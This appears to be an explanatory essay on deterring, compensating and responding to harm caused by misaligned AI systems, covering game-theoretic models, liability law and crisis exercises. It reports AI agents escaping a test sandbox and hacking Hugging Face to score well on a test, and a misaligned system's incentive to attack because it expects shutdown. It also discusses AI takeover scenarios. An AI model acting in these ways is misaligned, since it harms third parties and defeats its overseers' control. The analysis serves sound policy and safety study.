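States usually have plenty to lose, including territory, armies and trade, and their leaders generally want to stay in office. Suppose a government values its present position at 100, an unpunished attack at 120 and defeat at 0. It holds back as long as the chance of punishment is above one in six. It can judge the threat from its rival's forces and past conduct, and the rival knows where to strike back because a state's capital and borders stay in place. But deterrence also depends on attribution. A state that can pass off its own attack as the work of a rogue AI system lowers the chance of punishment, perhaps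 far enough to make the attack worthwhile.

Terrorist groups are harder to deter. Someone willing to die in an attack can't fear prison much, although leaders may fear for their lives and financiers for their money. If a group expects only 20 from restraint, 60 from an unpunished attack and again 0 from a punished one, the chance of punishment has to exceed two in three to deter it. Some groups welcome retaliation because it brings them recruits. If that makes a punished attack worth more to the group than an unpunished one ($P > W$), the threat of punishment encourages the attack. Groups can also split up and change their names, but a group that wants credit for its attacks has a reason to keep a recognisable identity.

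With a misaligned AI system, $R$ may be close to zero. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, point out that a company will want to shut down or retrain even a partly misaligned system. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, it is worth much less than a replacement at 80 percent. A system that foresees this expects to lose everything whether it attacks or not. With $R$ and $P$ both at zero, the right-hand side of the inequality is $(1-q)W$, which is positive if there is any chance of getting away with the attack. Salib and Goldstein compare this with the economist George Stigler's observation that someone who already faces the death penalty has no reason to fear further punishment.

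The argument depends on the system expecting to be caught. A misaligned system that has gone undetected for years, and achieves some of its goals while doing its job, has a lot to lose by attacking. Better methods for detecting misalignment could weaken deterrence, because the system would expect to gain less from behaving well. They also make an attack easier to stop, so they may still be worth having.

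A system also has to foresee how people will react before a threat can influence it. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that existing models can plan, track what people believe and deceive them, so this may not be an obstacle for long. A system that acts on habits learned in training might attack without considering the threat. Even a system that does consider it has little reason to believe that people will spare it for behaving well, because under current law its owner can break any promise to it.

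Copying complicates the requirement of a lasting identity. Suppose the system that directed the drones at the market runs on 1,000 servers and the government deletes one copy. If all the copies have the same goal and can coordinate, Salib and Goldstein would treat them as a single decision-maker, which can carry on without that server. To deter it, the government would have to threaten most of the hardware. If the copies have developed different goals, threatening all of them for one copy's attack works no better, because a copy that behaves well may still be deleted. Retraining creates a different difficulty, because the system remains but may no longer have the goal that made the threat effective.

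### A game between people and an AI system

Since threats can't make such a system much worse off, Salib and Goldstein propose giving it something to lose. Their argument rests on a two-player game between people and a misaligned AI system that is roughly as capable as people. They leave out weaker systems, which people can switch off, and systems too strong for people to resist.

For people, attacking means shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the system, it means doing whatever would stop people from pursuing their own goals. The system's payoff comes first in each cell of this table.

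| | People attack | People leave the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| **System attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **System leaves people alone** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The numbers are invented, but their order rests on the assumptions that a successful attacker takes over what the victim would have used, that fighting destroys part of it, and that it is better to strike than to be struck. If people attack, the system gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the system either way, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1000 each, although they would have had 3000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither side could gain by changing its move alone.

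One possible fix is a right not to be deleted. People could still make the system work almost entirely for them, but they could no longer destroy it. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an exploited system that obeys would then get a payoff of 1500 instead of 0, while people would get 3500 instead of 5000. The system would do better by obeying than by fighting back, which would get it 1000, and people would do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3000. The result is peaceful, but people are safe only as long as they exploit the system. If they left it alone, it would do better by attacking them.

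The arrangement is also fragile. Let $U$ be the payoff from attacking a side that doesn't fight back, and $t$ the amount that the right transfers to the system. The system obeys only if $t > 1000$, and people keep to their side only if $U - t > 3000$, so $U$ must exceed 4000. Salib and Goldstein show that if $U$ is 3999 instead of 5000, no transfer can produce the peaceful outcome, even though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody knows the real payoffs, so the arrangement is risky to rely on.

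The system also has reason to doubt that the right will last. People lose whatever the right gives the system, so they will always be tempted to revoke it. If they expect the system to grow stronger, they have another reason to attack while they can still win.

### Contracts in place of threats

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. These rights are meant to make peace more valuable to both sides, which a right against deletion can't do.

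Their example is an ordinary sale. A seller values some goods at 1, and a buyer who values them at 6 offers 3. If both keep their word, each ends up with 3. Without a court, the buyer does best by taking the goods and refusing to pay, and the seller does best by taking the money and keeping the goods. They therefore don't trade, and each has only 1. An enforceable contract makes cheating unprofitable. Under such a contract, an AI system could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goal.

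The two sides couldn't simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because if either broke it there might be no court left to enforce it. Small trades don't have this problem, and they can go on indefinitely. At 3 per trade, each side has 5001 after 1,667 trades, slightly more than it could have gained by a successful attack. With a long enough future of trade, the game becomes:

| | People attack | People trade |
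|---|---|---|
| **System attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **System trades** | 0, 5000 | more than 5000, more than 5000 |

Trade raises $R$ in the earlier inequality. It also makes ordinary penalties possible, since a court can fine a system that owns property.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* is an early formal treatment of the subject. The forum post *From Conflict to Coexistence* takes up its model and notes that almost no other formal work exists on games between people and AGI, because researchers on cooperative AI mostly study how AI systems interact with each other.

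Even with lasting trade, attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium alongside the peaceful one. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6000 to each side. A side that sees an even chance of being attacked expects 3000 from either trading or attacking first. If trade is worth 14,000, a side should keep trading unless it thinks an attack is more than 90 percent likely. So each side needs some confidence that the other will choose peace. Salib and Goldstein think law can help by giving everyone a shared expectation of how the others will behave.

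Peace also depends on both sides expecting trade to continue. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which gives less weight to later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That holds only when the discount is small. If each trade has a one in 1,000 chance of being the last, the two sides can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3000 to each side, and attacking is better again. Larger trades would solve the problem, but then the argument depends on how valuable the trade is compared with what an attacker could seize. Peace also requires that nobody know in advance when trade will end, because near a known end an attacker would have little left to lose.

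The evidence that trade prevents violence comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914, and nobody knows whether an AI system would respond to trade as people do.

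Perhaps the biggest uncertainty is whether people will have anything to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, because of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, at a cost of $500 in lost work, so she gains by paying a slower accountant $300. An AI system that is better than people at everything might likewise hire them to maintain its servers if doing the work itself would use up computer chips it needed for its own goal. This works if the scarce resource is chips, because people don't need chips to live. If the system is short of energy, which people also need, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

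They mention one possible deterrent for that situation, a "dead hand" that would automatically destroy resources valuable to the AI system if it took over. This would lower $W$, the reward for a successful attack, so it could deter a system that expects no mercy. It would also be dangerous to own, since a false alarm might set it off.

Rights of this kind have to exist before a crisis. A government facing a human faction can offer a ceasefire or an amnesty during the fighting and point to earlier ones it honoured. An AI system that is already attacking has no such record by which to judge an offer and could not enforce the promise in court, so for now responders would have to rely mainly on stopping it by force.

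## The case that a person or organisation must always answer

The third position is that somebody built, released or ran the AI system, and that this person or organisation should answer for any harm it causes. They could not defend themselves by saying that the AI did it. Threats and contracts, by contrast, both deal with the AI system itself.

Answering for harm can mean paying the victims or taking the blame and punishment. The position is much stronger on payment. The families of the people killed in the market need money from someone who has it, and under current law they can't sue an AI system. Punishment usually depends on what somebody knew or intended, so whether a person wanted the harm does matter here.

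### An employee and an AI agent

In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil compares the 2026 intrusion with the same act by a human. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face's servers to cheat on an internal exercise, prosecutors could have charged the employee under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Hugging Face could also have sued OpenAI. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired, trained and instructed them.

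If an AI agent does the same thing, prosecutors have no employee to charge. They would have to show that the company or its staff intended it. In *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said that nothing indicated the companies had directed their agents to enter another network. He thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to its developer, even if the agent did intend the break-in.

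Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, was more open to a case against a company that tests its agents recklessly. But recklessness alone may not be enough under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One of its offences covers damage caused recklessly, but only if the access that led to the damage was intentional.

The law professor Ryan Calo also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, he said that a company or individual would have to be at least reckless, which he defined as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. American criminal lawyers more often define recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial risk, and treat near certainty as knowledge. Under this looser definition of recklessness, a company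 that had already seen its agents escape would be at greater risk of prosecution.

Senator Josh Hawley also called OpenAI's conduct "reckless", in a letter to its chief executive reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), because the company hadn't acted more drastically once researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue. His accusation isn't a court finding, but it concerns what people did after they found out, which is easier to judge than what they should have predicted.

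FBI director Kash Patel took a narrow view when Hawley questioned him at a congressional hearing in September 2026. Patel said the bureau should go after people who create rogue models specifically to commit a crime. He added that it couldn't punish someone who built a model lawfully if a criminal then altered and spread it. Both examples involve a human criminal, so neither covers an agent that breaks into another company during a lawful test. On his approach, the FBI would presumably leave such a case to others.

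Requiring intent makes sense because prison is a harsh response to an engineering mistake. But the requirement also gives people a reason to keep their instructions vague. A manager who tells an AI agent to find out a rival's prices, and deliberately doesn't ask how, may benefit from a break-in that prosecutors can't prove the manager intended.

### Proving carelessness

A civil case has a lower burden of proof and doesn't require intent. But without an employee whose wrongdoing OpenAI is liable for, Hugging Face would have to show negligence, meaning that people at OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused Hugging Face's losses.

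Weil thinks the plaintiff's best argument would be that OpenAI acted unreasonably when it relaxed the models' safeguards for the test. He isn't sure this would work, because testing a less constrained model has benefits and a court would consider what OpenAI knew at the time. Yet this case is unusually easy to bring, because OpenAI has identified itself and published an account of its decision to weaken the safeguards, and it can afford to pay. Most victims of an AI agent would first have to find out whose agent it was.

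The remaining difficulty is proving fault. A plaintiff has to establish what reasonable care means in training, testing and containing one of the most capable models, then show that the developer fell short of it. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that the standard of care was "a bit unwritten" because no agent had done this before. Developers also hold most of the evidence, and even they can't verify whether a model is aligned.

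Calo expects later defendants to have more trouble claiming that nobody could have anticipated such an incident. By September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed similar incidents. The first victim therefore has the weakest case. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, said in July that companies should be accountable for such mistakes but that his own company wouldn't sue for the time being.

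Courts or legislators could also treat an AI agent as if it were an employee. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, describe how this would work. An employer who is liable for an employee's wrong takes on the employee's whole share of the fault. In one Pennsylvania case, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for having to pay the other defendants' shares as well.

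But an employer answers only for wrongs connected with the job. Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were trying to get a high score on a test that OpenAI had set them, so this rule would probably make OpenAI liable. An agent that pursued its own goal, picked up in training, would be more like the bouncer who left his post. So the rule would work well when an agent does its job by illegal means, but fail when the agent is more deeply misaligned. In the version of the market attack that no one ordered, the families might get nothing from whoever deployed the drones.

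### Tigers and their keepers

Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even when one took reasonable care, avoids this problem. American law already applies it to blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. If a tiger escapes and mauls someone, the keeper must pay, regardless of how good the cage was or why the tiger attacked.

Strict liability is meant for activities that remain substantially dangerous even after reasonable precautions. Weil argues that developing the most capable AI systems is one of them. OpenAI had trained its models to follow rules against this kind of conduct, and it tested them in an isolated environment with very limited network access. The agents got out even though these precautions weren't obviously careless.

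Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, also used a tiger as his example in the Associated Press story, but he held its owner responsible for not locking the cage. This is a negligence rule, and it would excuse a developer who had put good safeguards in place. Tokson notes that people disagree about which of these rules should apply, and some would excuse a developer for an accident that nobody could have foreseen or avoided.

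Strict liability could discourage useful work. OpenAI was testing for dangerous abilities, which the public presumably wants it to do. This objection is weaker if the rule also applies after release, because a developer that skipped the tests would risk paying for a larger accident later.

A bigger problem is that the developer may not have enough money. An invented example shows how this weakens the incentive. A developer worth \$20 billion runs agents that have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a \$100 billion disaster, so the expected harm is \$100 million. A safeguard that costs \$30 million would halve the chance and save \$50 million in expected harm. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected saving is only \$10 million. If it thinks only about money, it won't buy the safeguard. In general, when a safeguard lowers the chance of a loss $H$ by $\Delta p$ and the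 developer has assets $A$,

$$\text{value to society} = \Delta p \cdot H, \qquad \text{value to the developer} = \Delta p \cdot \min(H, A).$$

Weil suggests requiring developers to carry insurance, starting when they first use a model internally. An insurer that had to cover the full \$100 billion would charge a developer less for having the safeguard, if it could check that the safeguard worked. But some disasters are too large to insure, or would trigger claims on too many policies at once. For these, he proposes punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) in smaller cases, where the developer can afford to pay.

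If the same example had 100 minor escapes for every disaster, the \$80 billion that a disaster's victims could not collect would come to \$800 million per minor escape. If courts added that sum to the damages for each minor escape, the developer would again expect to pay \$100 million in total, and a safeguard that halved both kinds of incident would be worth buying. American courts would probably resist such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the victim's compensation, and the loss from a minor escape might be only a few million dollars.

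Nguyen and colleagues report that no US jurisdiction has a strict liability rule for AI products, but legislators have introduced bills in Rhode Island and New York. Under these bills, as Weil describes them, the developer would pay when an AI system does something for which a human would be liable, unless a user or intermediary intended the conduct or was negligent. It would therefore still matter whether a person was also at fault. If a criminal directed the AI system, the victim would have to pursue the criminal, who may be abroad or have no money.

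### New rules in California and the European Union

In California, people or companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves in a civil suit by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. The legislature passed this rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as Assembly Bill 316, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to an analysis for the legislature, the concern is that tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs, traces responsibility to human action, and defendants can escape it when the harm has an independent cause.

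The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's ban "narrow but targeted". The ban doesn't make anyone liable, and a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or show that someone else was at fault. If a hospital's scheduling agent deletes patient records, the hospital can't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. In the hardest cases those two arguments are nearly the same, so AB 316 may help victims less than its wording suggests.

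The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further by revising the rules on defective products to explicitly include software. Manufacturers must pay for harm from a defective product even if they were not negligent, and a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December that year.

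The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. They normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must also presume the defect or the causal link if the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

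Another provision bears directly on whether people or an AI system caused the harm. A manufacturer's liability doesn't fall because a third party's act contributed to the damage. If a thief exploits a defect in a household AI agent to destroy a family's photographs, the manufacturer owes the family as much as if the agent had destroyed them unprompted. (The thief's liability is a separate matter.)

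Hugging Face would get little help from these rules. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes data and property used for professional purposes. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service, which a developer could argue about an unreleased model under test. Another exemption covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might try to claim it if a system had a hidden goal that no existing test could detect, so victims of a misaligned system could still go without compensation.

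### The responsibility gap

All these rules are about who pays. Philosophers have raised a more basic objection to the claim that somebody must always answer. They argue that sometimes nobody deserves the blame, and they call such a case a responsibility gap.

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that a person can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it works and writes a manual, and an operator who ignores the manual takes on the responsibility. A machine that learns can change its own rules while in use. Neither the maker nor the operator can then predict what it will do, so Matthias thought blaming them would be unjust. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic,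 or accept the gap.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that commits what would be a war crime and considered who could be responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The commanding officer sent it out but didn't determine whom it would attack. Punishing the machine makes little sense if it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he thought using such weapons was unethical.

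In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that after a serious wrong, people tend to want a guilty party to suffer for it. A robot isn't a suitable target, and its maker or owner may not have done anything bad enough to deserve retribution. The public may then turn on a scapegoat or lose faith in the courts. Compensation doesn't solve this, because a bereaved person can receive a large payment and still want someone put on trial.

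An obvious reply to Matthias is that someone chose to use a machine they couldn't predict. A commander who sends armed drones into a town without knowing what they will attack takes an enormous risk with other people's lives, and he can be blamed for that even if he couldn't foresee which square they would hit. This answers much of the argument, but it doesn't make the commander a murderer, and it doesn't work against someone who had good reason to think the machine safe. The remaining gap in responsibility is the difference between blame for taking a risk and blame for a killing.

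Daniel Tigard denied that the gap exists in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argued that responsibility takes several forms, such as explaining what happened and accepting sanctions, and that people have enough ways of holding one another, and perhaps machines, responsible. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compared autonomous weapons with other engineered products. Nobody expects a bridge to carry no risk of collapse. Regulators set a tolerable failure rate, and if a bridge that meets the standard still collapses, there may be nobody to blame, and that may not be unjust.

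Danaher himself later argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he pointed out that some decisions involve a wrong whichever option a person takes, such as choosing which patient gets the last ventilator. Leaving part of such a choice to a machine could spare people guilt. This argument is more convincing for a hospital than for a military, where fear of blame helps restrain commanders.

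The gap weakens the third position least if courts decide compensation separately from guilt. Strict liability lets the families collect compensation without treating the manufacturer as guilty of murder. It leaves Danaher's retribution gap open, and how much that matters depends on whom people blame when a machine causes harm.

### How people blame humans and machines

The largest of these experiments found that people apply different standards to humans and machines. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo reports experiments that randomly assigned 5,904 people to read about either a person's act or a machine's. The acts and results were otherwise the same. In one scenario an excavator accidentally digs up a grave, and in another a tsunami alert fails to reach a coastal town.

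Participants forgave machines less than people for accidents, especially those that caused physical injury. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo describes a statistical model of their ratings. How wrong participants judged a machine's act to be depended almost entirely on the harm it did. For a person's act, it depended on the harm multiplied by how intentional the act seemed, so they judged a harmful accident much less wrong. However, Hidalgo (2021) notes that participants rated human bias as slightly more harmful and less moral than the same bias in a machine.

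The pattern changes when a person and a machine are both involved. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) had people read about cars in which a main driver steered and a second driver could take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and in every case the car killed a pedestrian. When only the second driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more than the main driver, whether it was a human or a machine. When the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, participants blamed the human more than the machine. The difference was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first study, which had 786 participants.

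The machine was rated less responsible when it shared the driving with a human. As the main driver, it scored 57 for blame and causal responsibility when the second driver was human, and 68 when both drivers were machines. In the next study, a fully automated car scored 76. The extra blame on humans appeared in all five studies, but it ranged from about 17 points to under 3 in the largest study, which had 2,000 participants, so the direction seems more reliable than the size.

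More recent experiments use AI agents. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had British and American participants rate blame for a bank hack from 0 to 100. In some versions, a user ordered the hack and an AI system carried it out. In others, the user asked only for money, and the system chose to hack the bank to get it. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instructions and a person acted on them.

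| What happened | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 57 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |

In the first two rows, the human gets 87 points in either role, and the AI system gets much less. When the hacker chose the method, participants put most of the blame on the hacker, but a human hacker still got 20 points more than an AI system for the same choice. Participants therefore distinguished an obedient AI system from one that acted on its own initiative, but it made no significant difference whether the system had chosen only the method or also the goal.

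Another of their experiments added the developer, who had either ignored a test that revealed the danger or failed to run any tests. Participants held the developer highly responsible for causing the harm and reduced their ratings of the user, while their ratings of the AI system hardly changed. They judged the developer much the same in both cases, though a criminal court could treat the two very differently. Carro and Lagnado contrast these results with the idea of a responsibility gap, since people readily find a human to hold responsible even when they think the AI system played a leading part. This somewhat eases the worry about Danaher's retribution gap, but it doesn't answer Matthias, who asked whether such blame would be fair.

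Nguyen and colleagues found that people can also blame the wrong person. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a faked kidnapping and deleted business data. Each juror divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, its user and the system. About 36% gave the system some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

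If the deployer ought to answer for its system, the system's share of the blame should go to the deployer. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the system, some of that share went to the victim or the user. Rescaling explains part of this, because the others' percentages have to rise when one party drops out. But in 26 of the 95 judgments where rescaling was possible, the victim or user got more than rescaling would explain.

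One juror first put 10% of the fault on the victim, 40% on the deployer, 35% on the user and 15% on the system. When the system was excluded, the same juror put 25% on the victim, 30% on the deployer and 45% on the user. Under the usual rule of reducing compensation by the victim's share, a victim who had lost \$100,000 would be entitled to \$75,000 instead of \$90,000, although the facts hadn't changed.

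### Is the difference in blame justified?

Some of the difference in how people judge humans and AI systems is reasonable. It makes sense to react strongly to a machine's accident, because other copies of the same software may be about to have the same accident, while one person's slip is little evidence about anyone else. That justifies recalling the machine, but not calling it wicked. It is also reasonable to blame a person who obeys an order to hack a bank more than an AI system that does so, if the person was freer to refuse. But developers can train models to refuse such orders, so some of the blame that people spare an obedient system should go to its developer.

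Blaming whichever human is nearby is harder to defend. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. Awad and colleagues worried that juries who blame drivers in this way would fail to make manufacturers fix faulty systems, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed instead of leaving the standards to the courts.

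Shifting a machine's fault onto the victim is worse, since it makes the injured person pay for a mistake in somebody else's product. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making every careless deployer or user of such a system liable for the full amount the victim is owed, so that the victim can collect from whichever has money. In the example above, if the user were bankrupt, the victim could get \$75,000 from the deployer instead of \$30,000. The victim would still lose the other \$15,000, which the juror had moved from the machine to the victim.

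## How officials responded when the attacker was unknown

The players in RAND's crisis exercise had to recommend a response to an attack before they knew who was behind it. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months starting in spring 2025 and published the results that October.

In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group was all officials, while the third had one official and eleven analysts.

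The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later, when investigators had established that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

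### Three suspects and three responses

In the first turn, all four groups debated who the attacker was, because the answer would lead them to very different responses. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread.

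Participants thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking for China's help with a global emergency. The responses to terrorists and to a rogue AI agent both depend on that help, and only the response to a Chinese attack rules it out. The main division is therefore between China and the other two suspects rather than between people and AI systems, which fits Ngo's emphasis on an actor's size and position.

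Participants also looked for "no-regret" measures, which they would take whoever was responsible. They listed strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Actor-neutral measures like these did well in the expected-loss example.

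Calling these measures "no-regret" is a little optimistic, because isolating a data centre may also cut off the hospitals and banks that use it, and China might mistake stronger military defences for preparations for war. Participants recognised part of this problem and asked for estimates of the social and economic effects of emergency measures. They also doubted that the government could carry out a mass shutdown. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest machines, which would require help from the companies that make and run them, including some abroad. Some participants suggested physical off switches, since an attacker who controls a robot's software could presumably block a remote command.

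In the second turn, after learning who the attacker was, every group wanted to counterattack, but nobody was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In two runs, participants disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Many thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

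### Limits of the exercise

Four runs are too few to show how officials in general would behave, and two-thirds of the participants weren't officials. The participants were also playing roles, so none of them faced the real consequences of starting a war. Smith and colleagues identified the main issues from notes on the discussions. They didn't publish how many participants preferred each option or run a statistical test, and they changed the scenario slightly between runs.

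The design also made some of the findings more likely. The organisers asked participants to consider attribution, so it isn't surprising that it came up in every run. They deliberately emphasised loss of control, and the second turn always revealed that AI agents were responsible. No group played a version in which China had ordered the attack or investigators had accused the wrong actor. The exercise therefore shows that participants believed they needed early attribution, but not that it would have improved their decisions.

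### How certain to be before retaliating

An invented example helps explain why they might need it. Suppose the government suspects one state. Retaliation is worth +10 if that state is guilty, because it discourages further attacks. If the state is innocent, retaliation is worth −100, because it starts a war with the wrong country and leaves the real attacker free. Containment, such as isolating infected systems, is worth +4 either way. If $p$ is the probability that the state is guilty, retaliation is better than containment when

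$$10p - 100(1-p) > 4.$$

This requires $p$ to be greater than 104/110, or about 0.95.

| Probability that the state is guilty | Expected value of retaliation | Value of containment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −45 | 4 |
| 0.80 | −12 | 4 |
| 0.90 | −1 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 4 |

A president who is 90% sure should therefore still choose containment. The threshold for retaliating is $(C+H)/(G+H)$, where $G$ is the gain from retaliating against a guilty state, $H$ is the loss from retaliating against an innocent one, and $C$ is the value of containment. Suppose the guilty state is about to attack again and retaliation would stop it, which raises $G$ from 10 to 50. The threshold then falls to about 0.69. Participants in the RAND exercise likewise said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. But if retaliation would start a disastrous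 war even with a guilty state, $G$ may be lower than $C$, and no amount of certainty would justify retaliating.

To get from even odds to the original threshold, the government would need evidence about 17 times as likely to turn up if the state is guilty as if it is innocent. Such evidence could be hard to find when the attackers are AI agents. For example, if investigators discovered that the agents run on a Chinese company's model, they would have found the same thing whether the Chinese government had ordered the attack, the agents had escaped from the company, or a criminal in another country had rented them.

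### The cost of waiting

Waiting for better evidence makes sense if the benefit of the evidence outweighs the harm from the delay. Suppose the president thinks the state is 80% likely to be guilty and investigators can settle the matter within a week. Choosing containment now and never retaliating has a value of 4. If the president waits, there is an 80% chance of correctly choosing retaliation, which has a value of 10, and a 20% chance of choosing containment, which has a value of 4. The average is 8.8, so waiting is better than containment now as long as the delay reduces that average by less than 4.8.

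The delay probably harms containment more than retaliation. A government can still retaliate against a guilty state a week later, although a slow response might encourage that state to attack again. AI agents that copy themselves may be on many more machines by then, as they were in RAND's second turn. A government that doesn't know who the attacker is should therefore usually start containment at once and wait for better evidence before retaliating.

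The United States can both contain the harm and retaliate when containment only requires work at home, such as isolating an American data centre. It then gets the payoff of 4 from containment whether or not it retaliates, so retaliation only has to be worth more than 0. This lowers the threshold for retaliation from about 0.95 to about 0.91, which is still high.

Officials can't both contain the attack and retaliate when containment requires the suspect's help. If infected servers are in China, American officials need Chinese officials to shut them down, and they won't get that help after bombing a Chinese base. They may also have to choose if an emergency shutdown would disable the networks that the military needs for a counterattack. A government that cooperates first can still retaliate later, though it may have revealed some of its defences to a possible enemy, while starting with an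 air strike probably ends the chance to cooperate.

### Three games with different levels of certainty

Harding and Dickson describe a similar exercise in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, published in September 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington. In three games, experts from government, industry and research played cabinet members after a deadly cyberattack. The suspect was a different state in each game, and the intelligence agencies' confidence also varied.

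| Suspect | Attack | Deaths | Confidence in attribution | Participants' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Power grid, in winter | A few, indirectly | Very low | Split over whether to act before they were sure |
| China | Water plant in Chicago | More than in the Russia game | Low | Concentrated on the threat to Taiwan |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | Wanted military strikes immediately |

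Participants were slower and more tentative when they were less sure who the attacker was, roughly as the retaliation example recommends. But the death toll and the suspect's military strength changed along with the certainty. Participants might have called for air strikes after thousands of deaths even with weak evidence, and they might have been more careful with a nuclear power even with strong evidence. Harding and Dickson acknowledge the problem and want to run more games that change one feature at a time.

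The Russia game suggests that waiting to identify the attacker can do less harm than it seems to. Some participants wanted to blame Russia publicly before the intelligence agencies reached a conclusion, because they worried that hesitation would invite more attacks. But the cyber experts warned that a counterattack on Russian infrastructure would probably take weeks to prepare. Investigators could use those weeks to look for the culprit without delaying the counterattack.

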